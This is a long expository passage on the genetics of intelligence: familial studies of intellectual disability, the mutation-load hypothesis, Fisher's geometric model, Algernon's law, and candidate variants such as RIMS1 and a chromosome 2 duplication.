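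Twin comparisons helped separate the effects of genes and upbringing in mild disability. Among Swedish twins, the co-twins of those who scored 1 averaged 1.96 if identical and 2.78 if fraternal. From these scores, Reichenberg and colleagues estimated that genes account for 46% of the gap between the low scorers and the population average, and the shared home for 30%. Their estimates for differences across the whole range were similar, at 55% and 28%.

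The upper end of the range shows no sign of a break either. *Genetics and intelligence differences* describes a study of 11,000 twin pairs in which the heritability of scores was 0.50 in the top 15% and 0.55 in the rest. Among the Swedish conscripts, scores in the top 4% were also as familial and heritable as everyone else's.

### What the sibling comparison cannot detect

A difference in familiality is good evidence of different causes, but similar familiality is much weaker evidence of shared causes, as Reichenberg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a single inherited dominant variant causes a boy's mild disability. Each of his siblings has a one in two chance of carrying it, so on average they would score about halfway between his score and the population average, just as they would if thousands of common variants had caused it.

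The two explanations imply different spreads in the siblings' scores. A single variant would widen the spread by dividing the siblings into carriers and non-carriers. The siblings of Israelis with mild disability varied more than the population (an SD of 2.46 against 1.94), but the Swedish siblings varied slightly less (1.80 against 1.95), so the spread does not show which explanation is right.

The comparison for severe disability has a different weakness, because it includes only pairs in which one sibling had severe disability and the other did not. It would leave out two brothers who both had fragile X syndrome, which makes severe disability look less familial than it is. Recessive conditions are also hard to detect, because three in four siblings of an affected child are unaffected. A normal average among siblings therefore shows only that the cause does not lower scores throughout a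 family. The cause could still be inherited, rather than new or environmental.

A score of 1 is also not enough for a diagnosis, because nobody assessed how these men coped with daily life. Some may have scored low because they were ill, could not read well or did not want to serve. Reichenberg and colleagues reply that a low score did not exempt anyone from service and that good postings required a high score.

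Other Swedish data partly support the proposal. *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor* found a distinctly non-linear relation between the severity of older siblings' intellectual disability and the number of psychiatric diagnoses in their younger siblings. This fits a break somewhere in the range, although psychiatric diagnoses are a very indirect measure of IQ.

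Lichtenstein and colleagues found that a full sibling of someone with intellectual disability had 8.4 times the usual risk of it, and a first cousin had twice the usual risk, which fits inheritance through many variants. But when one twin had a diagnosis, the other also had one in 73% of identical pairs and only 9% of fraternal pairs. Common variants whose effects add up would not normally produce so large a difference, but new variants would, because identical twins share them and fraternal twins almost never do. Plomin, who also co-wrote the sibling study, considers whether interactions between genes could explain the difference but finds that they do not fit the pattern in other relatives.

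Plomin concludes that people with mild or moderate disability, who make up 90% of cases, are at the low end of the ordinary range. The evidence for this is fairly good for mild disability. But Reichenberg and colleagues did not test moderate disability separately, and the twin data suggest that new variants may matter well beyond the severe group.

### Ordinary differences as accumulated damage

Penrose's proposal does not specify what the ordinary differences consist of. They could also be a form of damage, caused by many slightly harmful variants instead of one very harmful one. A person's burden of such variants is called the mutation load.

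In an essay on his blog, reposted as *The genetics of stupidity* (2012), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell argued that variants that made human ancestors more intelligent would have spread until everyone had them, so they cannot explain why people differ now. New mutations are far more likely to do harm or nothing than to help. Mitchell suggested that geneticists stop looking for genes "for intelligence" and look for mutations that lower it, which might be quite different in different people. Intelligence would then partly reflect how well the whole body had developed.

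If the same genetic faults harm both the brain and the rest of the body, more intelligent people should be healthier on average, and they are. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, reports that someone with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely to survive to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. It cites a study in which genes explained 95% of the correlation between intelligence and lifespan. But a genetic correlation does not show that shared faults are the cause. The same correlation would appear if genes raised intelligence and intelligent people lived longer because they smoked less or found better doctors.

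Mitchell also cites a study by Yeo and colleagues, in which people with a larger burden of rare deletions and duplications scored lower (r = −0.3). That correlation is probably far too strong. About 8% of people in Kumar and colleagues' data carried such a variant. For a correlation of −0.3, carriers would have to score about 17 IQ points lower than non-carriers on average, and Kumar and colleagues' much larger study found no effect near this size.

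Gregory Cochran, then at the University of Utah, went further than Mitchell in *More thoughts on genetic load* (2012). He proposed that most variation in the normal range comes from differences in the number of slightly harmful mutations. One highly damaging mutation often affects several organs and gives a person an unusual appearance, while a hundred mild ones push development in many directions, so they may lower IQ without any visible sign. This would explain why severe disability so often comes with distinctive physical features and mild disability usually does not.

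The Stanford geneticist Gerald Crabtree concluded that human intelligence has been declining as mutations accumulate in the thousands of genes it depends on. Mitchell favoured mutation load as an explanation of differences between people, but he rejected Crabtree's conclusion. He told Popular Science's *Are People Getting Dumber?* that Crabtree "ignores the other side of the equation, which is selection", and he published a reply, *Genetic entropy and the human intellect* (2013). In 2016 the geneticist Michael Lynch made a similar argument, that physical and mental performance is falling by 1% per generation. Maxwell objects in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics* that this figure comes from an argument about relaxed selection, not from any measurement of performance.

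### How common a harmful variant can become

Both sides of these disputes rely on mutation–selection balance, the steady state in which new harmful variants arise as fast as selection removes them. Let q be the share of copies of a gene that carry a harmful variant, and μ the chance per generation that a working copy mutates into a harmful one. Someone with two harmful copies has a fraction s fewer children than average. Someone with one harmful copy has a fraction hs fewer, where h is the size of the one-copy reduction relative to the two-copy reduction.

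While harmful copies are rare, nearly every gene copy is a working one, so mutation adds about μ to their share in each generation. Nearly all the harmful copies are in people who have only one, so selection removes about hs × q. The share stops changing when these are equal:

μ ≈ hs × q, and therefore q ≈ μ / (hs)

Suppose, for illustration, that a gene breaks in one egg or sperm in 100,000:

| | Severe variant | Mild variant |
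|---|---|---|
| Cost to a carrier (hs) | 1 (no children) | 0.01 (1% fewer children) |
| Share of gene copies affected (q) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who carry one (about 2q) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Carriers in whom the variant is new | All | 1 in 100 |

The formula does not apply to a fully recessive variant, because one copy does not reduce fitness (h = 0) and selection acts only on people with two. The variant's equilibrium frequency is then q ≈ √(μ/s). With the same mutation rate and s = 1, about one person in 160 carries a harmful copy, although only one in 100,000 has the condition. This is why carriers of recessive disorders such as phenylketonuria are common.

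The balance also explains why having an older father raises the risk of severe disorders much more than the risk of slightly lower ability. *Paternal Age and Genetic Load* (Cochran and Harpending, 2013) uses data in which two 30-year-old parents pass on about 60 new single-letter changes, 45 of them from the father. A 45-year-old father raises the total to 90. His child's risk of a severe new variant is 50% higher, but the child has only about 0.5% more of the mild variants in the table, because 99% of those come from earlier generations.

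Multiplying the proportion of carriers by the harm to each carrier's survival and reproduction gives 2q × hs, or 2μ. Severe and mild variants that arise equally often do the same total harm to the population, because the mild ones become proportionally more common. Cochran and Harpending estimate that among mutations that change a protein's building blocks, mild ones arise at least twice as often as severe ones. Mild variants should therefore account for most of the total harm.

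This result is less helpful to the mutation-load hypothesis than it seems, because lowering the average is not the same as making people differ. Suppose that the severe variant in the table costs 50 IQ points and the mild one half a point, in line with their effects on the number of children. Each lowers the population's average by 0.001 of a point. But the contribution to the variance depends on the square of the effect:

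contribution to variance ≈ 2q × (loss in IQ points)²

For the severe variant this is 0.05, and for the mild one it is 0.0005, a hundred times less. Very mild variants lower nearly everyone's score by a similar amount, so they explain little of the difference between people. The hypothesis works only if many variants lower IQ considerably but barely reduce how many children people have.

KDM5B seems to be of roughly this kind. A faulty copy lowers IQ by about 8 points, yet one in 1,900 UK Biobank participants has one. If the gene breaks at the rate assumed above, the formula implies that carriers have only about 4% fewer children. But even KDM5B contributes only about 0.035 to an IQ variance of 225 (15 squared). Explaining half of the variance would take more than 3,000 genes like it, and Chen and colleagues found only eight.

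### Rare and common variants in the ordinary range

Cochran predicted that searches for particular variants linked to intelligence would fail, because slightly harmful mutations are individually rare. Mitchell also counted the failure of such searches as support, and in 2012 they had found none. Later searches have found many. In *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) report 550 independent common variants linked to scores on UK Biobank's reasoning test.

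Common variants together explain about 20% of the variation in adult scores. Van den Berg and colleagues give estimates from 16% to 23%, depending on which scores they include. Comparisons within families, which remove most of the influence of home and social background, also give about 20%. Rare variants in the protein-coding part of the genome explain 1%, according to an estimate cited in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026).

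Both figures are probably too low. People who take the Biobank test twice get scores that correlate at only about 0.6, and correcting for this would raise 20% to about 33% and 1% to 1.7%. The figure for rare variants may need a second correction. Most rare variants are too rare to study one at a time, so researchers usually add them up within each gene, which mixes harmful variants with harmless ones. *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* puts the loss at 79% of the variation that rare coding variants explain. If the same loss applies to intelligence, correcting for it alone would raise the 1% to about 5%.

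Twin studies put the heritability of general intelligence at 60–80%, which leaves a large gap that a supporter of mutation load could attribute to rare variants outside the coding regions. Many of these variants affect how active a gene is, and Cochran and Harpending suspect that most have mild effects. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* points out that this explanation requires fairly strong selection on the genes involved, because variants stay rare mostly when selection keeps removing them.

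In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people, including the parts that do not code for proteins. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the genetic variants they studied accounted for about 88% of the heritability that family studies find. Rare variants contributed 20 percentage points and common variants 68. If intelligence resembles the average trait, rare variants cause a little under a quarter of the inherited differences that DNA data can explain.

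Common variants are unlikely to be damage in the way a broken gene is. A child inherits six billion letters of DNA with about 60 new changes, a mutation rate of about one in 100 million per letter. At that rate, a change to one particular letter that reduced the number of children by 1% would settle at about one copy in a million. A variant found in a fifth of all gene copies must therefore have been nearly harmless to reproduction, or even helpful, for most of its history. The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* explains that common variants usually leave genes undamaged and often influence how active they are. One version of a gene may go with slightly higher scores than the other even though both work.

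### Do very high scorers carry fewer harmful variants?

If ordinary differences were mostly due to mutation load, people with very high scores should be unusually free of harmful variants. But by the strict count in UK Biobank, about 84% of Fenner and colleagues' participants had no rare loss-of-function variant in a constrained gene, so lacking such variants cannot be what distinguishes the top 2%.

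Some difference should still exist. If carriers lose about one IQ point on average, roughly 14% of people with IQs above 130 would be carriers, compared with 16% of all people. A study would need many thousands of high scorers to detect a gap that small.

*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* describes a test of a broader count in 1,596 Scots who had taken intelligence tests at age 11 and again in their seventies. The total number of rare protein-altering variants a person carried did not predict their score at either age. A study of this size should normally have detected an effect if the count explained even 2% of the differences in scores. But the researchers used a chip that detects only known variants, so they would have missed many of the rarest and most harmful ones. They also gave harmless and damaging variants the same weight.

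The size of the required effect is also a problem. Suppose that people carry 100 slightly harmful variants on average. By chance alone, the number would vary with an SD of 10, the square root of 100. For these variants to explain half of the variation in IQ, each would have to lower IQ by about one point. If they explain 1%, each lowers it by only about 0.15 of a point. Fenner and colleagues measured a one-point loss, but for a much rarer and more damaging kind of variant.

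### Effects that change between ages 4 and 16

Most of these figures come from middle-aged adults, and the balance between rare and common variants may differ in children. Malawsky and colleagues studied 6,495 children born around Bristol in the early 1990s, using IQ tests at ages 4, 8 and 16. They scored each child's burden of rare harmful variants by adding up the estimated reduction in reproductive success from losing one copy of each affected gene, so a variant in a strongly constrained gene counted for more.

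Children with a higher burden of rare loss-of-function variants had lower IQs, but this link weakened as they grew up, while the link between common variants and IQ strengthened. Over ten years, the IQ difference associated with one SD of a polygenic score for schooling grew by about 0.033 SD, or half an IQ point. The corresponding difference for rare variants shrank by 0.024 SD. Both changes are small, but they go in opposite directions, so better tests at older ages cannot easily explain both.

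The changes also occurred in different parts of the IQ range. At age 4, a heavier burden of loss-of-function variants lowered the 5th percentile of IQ (about 75) 3.9 times as much as it lowered the 95th (about 125). A heavy burden therefore went with a wider spread of scores and a lower average. By age 16, the difference between the two ends was no longer detectable, mainly because the effect at the low end had faded. The influence of common variants grew in the middle and at the top of the range.

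Malawsky and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fading. Rare variants often affect organs besides the brain, and a child who spends much of infancy in hospital with a heart defect may catch up after treatment. Development may also compensate for the loss of one gene copy over time. Either would help explain how a parent with no apparent disability can pass a damaging variant to a child who is clearly affected.

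The result needs some caution, because only 1,012 children took the test at age 4. Malawsky and colleagues estimated the missing scores from the children's later IQs and other information. School grades and data from two other British cohorts broadly supported the pattern, but no other study has tracked IQ in enough children with suitable genetic data to repeat the main analysis.

Children at the low end of the ordinary range therefore seem to carry more rare harmful variants than those in the rest of the range, at least in early childhood. This makes Penrose's division less sharp, since these variants matter among children near the border of mild disability as well as among those far below it. Their total effect was still modest. Loss-of-function and harmful missense variants together explained 1.4% of the variation at age 4, more than premature birth (0.35%) or the mother's illness during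 pregnancy (0.18%).

### How much of the ordinary range looks like damage?

The answer depends on what counts as damage. Rare variants that alter or disable proteins are the most similar to the changes that cause the disorders, and they explain something like 1–5% of ordinary differences in adult scores. All rare variants together, including those outside genes, might explain about a quarter of the inherited differences, if intelligence is like other traits. This is an upper estimate of damage's share, because a variant can be harmless and rare only because it is recent.

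Common variants seem to account for most of the remaining inherited variation, and the rest of the variation comes from upbringing, illness, chance and measurement error. A weak form of the mutation-load hypothesis, in which rare harmful variants lower some people's IQ by a few points and a small number of people's by far more, fits the evidence well. The strong form, in which nearly everyone's position in the range reflects how much damage their mutations do, is probably wrong. An IQ of 40 usually has a specific cause that a doctor may be able to find, but most people with an IQ of 90 have no such cause.

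## Why is it easier to damage intelligence than to raise it?

The genetic changes with the largest known effects on IQ all lower it. Boys who lack the protein FMRP lose about 75 points, and no known variant adds anything close to that. When deleting a stretch of DNA lowers scores, duplicating it usually does too. The simplest explanation is that a working system has many more ways to fail than to improve.

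A gene with 1,500 letters that code for a protein has 4,500 possible single-letter changes, because each letter can change into three others. About 4% of such changes create an early stop signal, so nearly 200 of them would cut the protein short. Removing any one of the 1,500 letters would cause a frameshift. Most of these early stop signals and frameshifts would leave a gene copy that doesn't work. Making the protein work better requires a particular swap at a particular place, and there may be only a few such swaps, or none.

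The counting argument doesn't account for the size of a change. Without that, it implies that nearly every change does harm, which would make it hard to explain how human brains evolved from smaller ones.

### Fisher's geometric model

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher explained why large random changes to an organism are more likely to be harmful than small ones. He compared an organism to a microscope. A large random turn of the knobs will almost certainly blur the image, while a very small turn is about as likely to sharpen it as to blur it. *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) sets out the mathematics behind the comparison.

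A geometric model represents an organism as a point whose coordinates are its values for n independent traits. The optimum is the point where every trait has its best value, and d is the organism's distance from it. Fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, falls as d grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

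Let c be the fraction of the step that points towards the optimum. It is 1 for a step straight towards it, 0 for a step sideways and −1 for a step straight away. The ordinary rule for triangles gives the new distance:

(new distance)² = d² + r² − 2drc

The mutation therefore helps only if c is greater than r/2d. When there are many traits, a random step is nearly always close to sideways, because only one direction leads to the optimum and a great many do not. The average of c is 0 and its SD is 1/√n. The value needed, r/2d, is r√n/2d SDs above that average, so

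chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x SDs above the mean. The approximation works when n is above about 10. For an organism with 100 traits at a distance of 1 from the optimum, it gives these results:

| Size of change (r) | r√n/2d | Chance of improvement | Distance after a sideways step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.0002 |
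| 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.001 | 1.17 |

Large random changes almost always do harm because, as a step gets longer, the importance of its sideways part grows faster than that of its useful part. Suppose a mutation is fairly lucky and c is 0.1. In the formula for the new distance, the helpful term 2drc is 0.004 for the smallest change in the table, and the harmful term r² is 0.0004. For the largest change, the helpful term is 0.12 and the harmful term is 0.36. The largest step is 30 times as long as the smallest, which makes the benefit 30 times as large and the harm 900 times as large.

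A change is less likely to help an organism with more traits. For a change of size r = 0.2, the chance of improvement is 0.31 with 25 traits and 0.02 with 400. A change is more likely to help an organism that starts farther from the optimum. A change of size 0.6 has almost no chance of helping at a distance of 1, but a 0.16 chance at a distance of 3.

Experiments with microbes support this last prediction. Tenaillon cites work by Silander and colleagues on viruses that infect bacteria, in which as many as 20% of mutations were beneficial in the least fit strains and none were detectably beneficial in the fittest. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* tested the same idea with six founder strains whose protein-making machinery had defects of differing severity. Populations from three of the founders gained 5, 10 and 12 mutations in that machinery, and those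 from the other three gained none. Populations from less fit founders gained more of these mutations (r = −0.993).

Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt through very small changes. Motoo Kimura later corrected him by pointing out that a new variant starts in a single individual and will probably disappear by chance if it helps only slightly. Medium-sized changes therefore contribute most to adaptation, because they are less likely to do harm than large changes and less likely to disappear than small ones.

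### What the model leaves out

Bataillon (2022), in *Genetics of adaptation and fitness landscapes*, suspects that Fisher meant the model as a "rhetorical toy". Its basic form assumes that there is one optimum, that fitness falls equally fast in every direction from it, and that every mutation affects all traits at once. Real mutations are less random in direction. Losing a copy of FMR1 or DYRK1A, for example, always reduces the amount of one protein. Nobody knows how many independent traits a brain has, so the figures in the table show the shape of the relation and do not estimate the odds for any human gene.

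The optimum may also move. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) found that the effects of the beneficial mutations that spread then depend largely on how fast the environment changes relative to the population's ability to adapt. And there may be several optima. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Fisher's single smooth peak with rugged landscapes, in which a population can get stuck on a low peak because every path to a higher one crosses a valley of lower fitness.

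The human data still fit the general pattern. Common variants each shift IQ by a fraction of a point, and researchers find no sign that most of them are harmful, as expected if changes this small are almost as likely to help as to harm. Losing one copy of a constrained gene is a much larger change, and on average it lowers IQ.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Fisher's optimum is the combination of traits that leaves the most descendants, which need not be the combination that gives the highest intelligence. A brain could be close to that optimum but still far from the best design for reasoning. By the same formula, fairly large changes would then often raise intelligence, but their carriers would tend to have fewer children.

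In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this idea into a test for proposed ways of improving people, such as drugs or genetic changes. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" asks of each proposal, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the test in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, which sorts the good answers into altered trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary incapacity.

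In an altered trade-off, the benefits or drawbacks of a trait have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in a newborn. A variant that made the brain grow more before birth would once have raised the risk of starvation, and a larger head would have made birth more dangerous for mother and child. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced both risks. By contrast, nobody can say whether the reasons for sleeping as long as we do still apply, because scientists poorly understand some of sleep's functions. Drugs such as modafinil can keep people awake, but Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about reducing sleep.

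Value discordance means that people want things that do not increase the number of their descendants. Contraception is the clearest example, since natural selection would be unlikely to favour an easy way to switch off fertility. Mathematical ability may be another, because people can value it far more than its usefulness to hunter-gatherers would justify.

Evolutionary incapacity covers traits that would have been useful but evolution could not produce, or has not produced yet. For example, no animal could evolve to grow silicon chips. The human appendix may be an example of a local optimum. It can become fatally infected, so people might have been better off without one, but a slightly smaller appendix seems to raise the risk of infection, so natural selection would act against each small step towards losing it. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once, and a genetic engineer could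 likewise combine several changes that would each be harmful alone.

### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) made a stronger claim long before he drew the chart of the mouse, the chimpanzee and Einstein. In *Algernon's Law*, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, he wrote that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". He reasoned that if a simple mutation could make people much more intelligent without any disadvantage, it would already have occurred and spread.

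The law covers only changes that are both "simple" and "major", so neither a variant worth a third of an IQ point nor a large gain from thousands of variants together would break it. Yudkowsky also listed exceptions much like Bostrom and Sandberg's. Engineers might design sets of changes that offset one another's harms, which evolution would take aeons to assemble. A change may also benefit a person even if it makes their genes less likely to spread. He also thought that someone might accept being worse at many things to be extraordinarily good at one.

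The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that every simple mutation has already arisen often enough to spread if it was helpful. A given letter of DNA mutates in about one of every 100 million copies passed from parent to child. If the ancestral population had 10,000 people, a common estimate of its long-term effective size, it carried 20,000 copies of each letter. A particular change, say from A to G at one position, would then have arisen about once in 15,000 generations, or 400,000 years. Most new variants, even helpful ones, disappear by chance. If carriers have 1% more children, about 2% of such variants survive, and the expected wait for one that lasts is about 20 million years, which is longer than the human lineage has been separate from the chimpanzee's. With a 10% advantage the wait falls to about two million years, so a very helpful change would probably have spread by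 now, but a moderately helpful one could easily have failed to.

The law is much more convincing for changes that work by breaking a gene, because a gene can break in many ways. If a given gene breaks in one egg or sperm in 100,000, the same population would produce a broken copy every five generations. If the broken copies gave a 1% advantage, one would become established about every 250 generations, or 7,000 years. If losing a copy of some gene made people much more intelligent and did no harm, the loss would almost certainly have spread long ago.

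A variant that survives may still be rare for a very long time. Bostrom and colleagues consider one that raises fitness by 0.1% and starts in 0.01% of the population. The ratio of the variant to its alternatives starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of about 1.001 each generation, so the variant needs 9,200 generations to reach half of the population. For humans that is about 250,000 years. This calculation assumes that a single copy of the variant helps, and a recessive variant would spread far more slowly. Farming began roughly 400 generations ago, enough time for the variant to go from 0.01% to about 0.015%. If farming or city life made a particular kind of intelligence slightly more useful, most of the genetic response has yet to happen.

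### Where are the costs?

In the Slate Star Codex post that reported the link between IQ and lifespan, Scott Alexander went through the likely disadvantages of higher intelligence and found that most of the correlations run the other way. He was replying to the biologist PZ Myers, who had argued that higher intelligence involves trade-offs, just as a car with every part chosen for speed ends up uncomfortable and unsafe. People with higher IQ scores tend to be taller and physically fitter, and they have less heart disease, stroke and diabetes. For height, genetic studies suggest that shared genes explain part of the link.

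These correlations count against the idea that ordinary differences in intelligence come mainly from trade-offs with health, but some variants may still involve one. People with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars because some people have more money, even though nobody can spend the same money on both. Similarly, differences in mutation load could make health and intelligence go together, and hide variants that improve one but worsen the other. Alexander would be surprised if there were no trade-offs at all. Some trade-offs may also have mattered more in the past. A variant that made the brain need more food would do little harm in a country where nearly everyone has enough, and a modern health survey would not detect the harm it once did in famines.

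The economist David Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, suggests several disadvantages of high intelligence that a health survey would miss. Intelligent people may be better at noticing that their own goals conflict with having as many children as possible, and at pursuing those goals instead. A brain built for very high performance may also need more things to go exactly right during development, much as a sports car needs more repairs than a family car.

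His more original point is that the benefit of intelligence may depend on how many other people have it. A tall giraffe can eat leaves that shorter giraffes can't reach, but it needs more food and higher blood pressure. When few giraffes are tall, the extra leaves outweigh these disadvantages. As tall giraffes become more common, they strip the high branches, until tall and short giraffes do equally well. If intelligence is like this, a variant that raises it may be an advantage while it is rare but give no net benefit once it is common. The variant would then neither spread to everyone nor disappear, and it would not be the net disadvantage that Algernon's law predicts.

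Friedman offers no data, and his account is hard to test. Many common variants linked to intelligence seem to have had almost no net effect on reproduction, as expected if their benefits and drawbacks balanced. But the same would be true if their effects were so small that selection barely acted on them. The balance would also take a long time to settle, and it may not have had that time, because human ancestors' brains were growing for much of the past three million years.

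### Random changes and directed changes

The odds in Fisher's model apply to changes in a random direction. With 100 traits and a distance of 1 from the optimum, a random change of size 0.6 has about one chance in 740 of helping. Someone who knows where the optimum is can aim a change of the same size straight at it. That change is certain to help, because it cuts the distance from 1 to 0.4.

People who don't know the right direction can still find an improvement by testing random changes and discarding the harmful ones, which are the majority. At r = 0.2, someone who tries 20 random changes has a 97% chance of finding at least one that helps. At r = 0.6, someone who tries 1,000 has a 74% chance.

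Plant and animal breeders do something similar with the variants that a population already has. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began to breed maize for the amount of protein or oil in its kernels. Each year they sowed seed from the plants with the highest levels to continue one line, and from those with the lowest to continue another. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

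| | Starting population | Bred for high content | Bred for low content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

In this experiment, it was easier to keep raising oil and protein than to keep lowering them. According to *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, the low lines stopped changing, one because it had almost no oil left to lose and the other probably because seeds with any less protein could not survive. The high lines were still responding after a century. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes that the breeders had brought in no new plants from outside. When they reversed the selection on some low lines after 48 generations, the content quickly rose again because those lines still carried the variants for high oil and protein.

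*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines in which at least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. Small contributions can still add up to a plant unlike any in the original field. Suppose 100 variants each add one unit of oil, and each is present in half of the plants, independently of the others. Plants then have 50 of the variants on average, with an SD of 5. A plant with all 100 would be 10 SDs above average, and only about one plant in 10³⁰ would have them all by chance. Breeders can approach 100 by choosing plants with 60, crossing them, and choosing again among the offspring, whose average is already higher.

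Chickens have changed even faster. Researchers in Canada raised two strains of meat chicken on the same feed, one that breeders had left unselected since 1957 and a commercial one from 2005. The older birds weighed an average of 905 grams after 56 days, according to a University of Alberta account. The newer ones grew more than four times as fast and needed half as much feed for each gram they gained, according to the study's figures in Meat+Poultry's *feed additives not fueling chicken growth*. Selection for fast growth has also produced insatiable appetites and undesirable traits that probably come from the stress of growing so quickly. Such a bird would do badly in the wild, but farmers feed it and keep out the foxes, so breeders could push growth far beyond the level that natural selection had favoured.

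Neither maize oil nor body weight is much like intelligence, and 100 generations of selection might have side effects that a maize kernel can tolerate but a brain cannot. But the experiments show that a trait can rise far beyond its original range even though most large random changes do harm. Progress depends on how many useful variants are available and how quickly and accurately someone can recognise them. A breeder can measure the oil in a kernel and sow the next generation within a year. A hundred human generations would take about 2,500 years, and breeding people like maize would be cruel.

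## Has any single genetic change raised intelligence?

A single fault in any of hundreds of genes can cause intellectual disability, but researchers have proposed only a few single changes that might raise intelligence in people. The best known was found in a family whose members were losing their sight.

### A British family with failing eyesight

In 1998 researchers described a British family in which eight people over four generations had cone-rod dystrophy, a disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the retina. Their sight began to fail between the ages of 20 and 40. Researchers later found that the affected members carried a one-letter change in RIMS1, a gene active in the eye and the brain. The protein it encodes helps neurons release signalling chemicals at synapses.

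*Genetic enhancement of cognition in a kindred with cone–rod dystrophy* (Sisodiya, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) reported that the family members with this eye disease had unusually good cognitive abilities. In the most careful comparison, five of them had higher verbal IQs (p = 0.014) and did better overall (p = 0.006) than four siblings without the disease. The researchers had chosen the family for its eye disease, not its intelligence, which removes one obvious source of bias.

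Nine people is still a very small sample. If siblings' IQs vary around their family's average with an SD of about 11 points, comparing five people with four can reliably detect only a gap of roughly 15 points or more. So even if the effect is real, it is probably smaller than measured.

Sisodiya and colleagues also looked for RIMS1 changes in a group of Scots born in 1921. Common variants in the gene had no link with verbal IQ, and none of the 24 top scorers had a change that altered the protein. The second result means little, because a variant carried by one person in 4,000 would probably be missing from a group of 24 even if it made carriers five times as likely to be in it. Sisodiya and colleagues wrote that the gene's role needed much more work before anyone could accept it.

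A 2022 experiment in fruit flies provided a different kind of support. Mila Paul and colleagues put the same change into the flies' version of the gene and measured the electrical signals at their synapses. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Gene Mutation Causes Higher Intelligence*, the altered flies had more sites for releasing transmitter, more transmitter ready for release, and faster, more efficient release. The change therefore affects synapses, at least in flies, but the experiment did not test whether the flies learned better. Stronger signalling is also not always an advantage, since too much of it can cause seizures.

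### A second gene in the same family

The eye disease turned out to have another cause. In *Dominant Cone Rod Dystrophy, Previously Assigned to a Missense Variant in RIMS1*, Martin-Gutierrez, Schiff and colleagues (2022) noticed that the RIMS1 variant was too common to cause the disease. One database had 9 carriers among 34,003 people and another had 10 among 108,049, yet doctors were not seeing the disease in carriers outside the family. The researchers sequenced the whole genomes of several family members and found a variant in a different gene, PROM1, that was already known to destroy the retina. Every affected relative they could test had it, and the family's eyes looked like those of 27 other patients with the same variant.

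The two genes are on different chromosomes, so relatives had inherited both variants together by chance. In the original statistics, linkage to the RIMS1 region looked about 4,000 times as likely as coincidence, but odds like these will sometimes mislead researchers who test many families and many stretches of DNA.

This discovery removes much of the case for singling out RIMS1. Sisodiya and colleagues had argued that the RIMS1 variant was probably responsible for the higher scores, partly because the relatives who carried it had both the eye disease and better cognition. Two variants are now known to go with the higher scores, and the family is too small to separate their effects. The relatives with the eye disease still did better than their brothers and sisters, and RIMS1 may still be the reason, as Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge.

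PROM1 alone does not look like a good explanation. *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy* (Wright, Rodriguez-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes two other families with the same PROM1 variant. In one family, three of the four affected people had average to superior verbal memory, but in the other, one person was average and one had delayed verbal learning.

Vision loss could also be part of the answer. People who can't see well have to rely on memory and language, and many studies have found that blind people do better than sighted people on tests of these abilities. But this explanation works best for people who lost their sight in early childhood, and the British family lost theirs as adults.

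The new finding also removes a convenient answer to the evolutionary optimality challenge. When the RIMS1 variant seemed to cause blindness, that explained why it had not spread. If a variant made people much more intelligent without causing blindness, its rarity would need another explanation, which may simply be that the variant is too recent to have spread.

Data from the UK Biobank could now settle fairly easily whether the RIMS1 variant raises intelligence. About 40 to 120 of its sequenced participants should carry the variant, judging by its frequencies in the two databases, and nearly all of them should be free of the eye disease. If even 40 carriers took the reasoning test, their average would have a standard error of about 2.4 IQ points, so a 15-point gain would be unmistakable.

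### The duplication at 2q12.3

The second candidate is a duplication on the long arm of chromosome 2, which was associated with higher scores in a much larger study. Huguet, Renne and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of gene dosage on cognitive ability*, searched for deletions and duplications in the same 258,292 people that Kumar and colleagues studied. They tested deletions of 241 genes and duplications of 596, each found in at least 30 people. Nine deletions and ten duplications were associated with lower scores, and only the chromosome 2 duplication was associated with higher scores.

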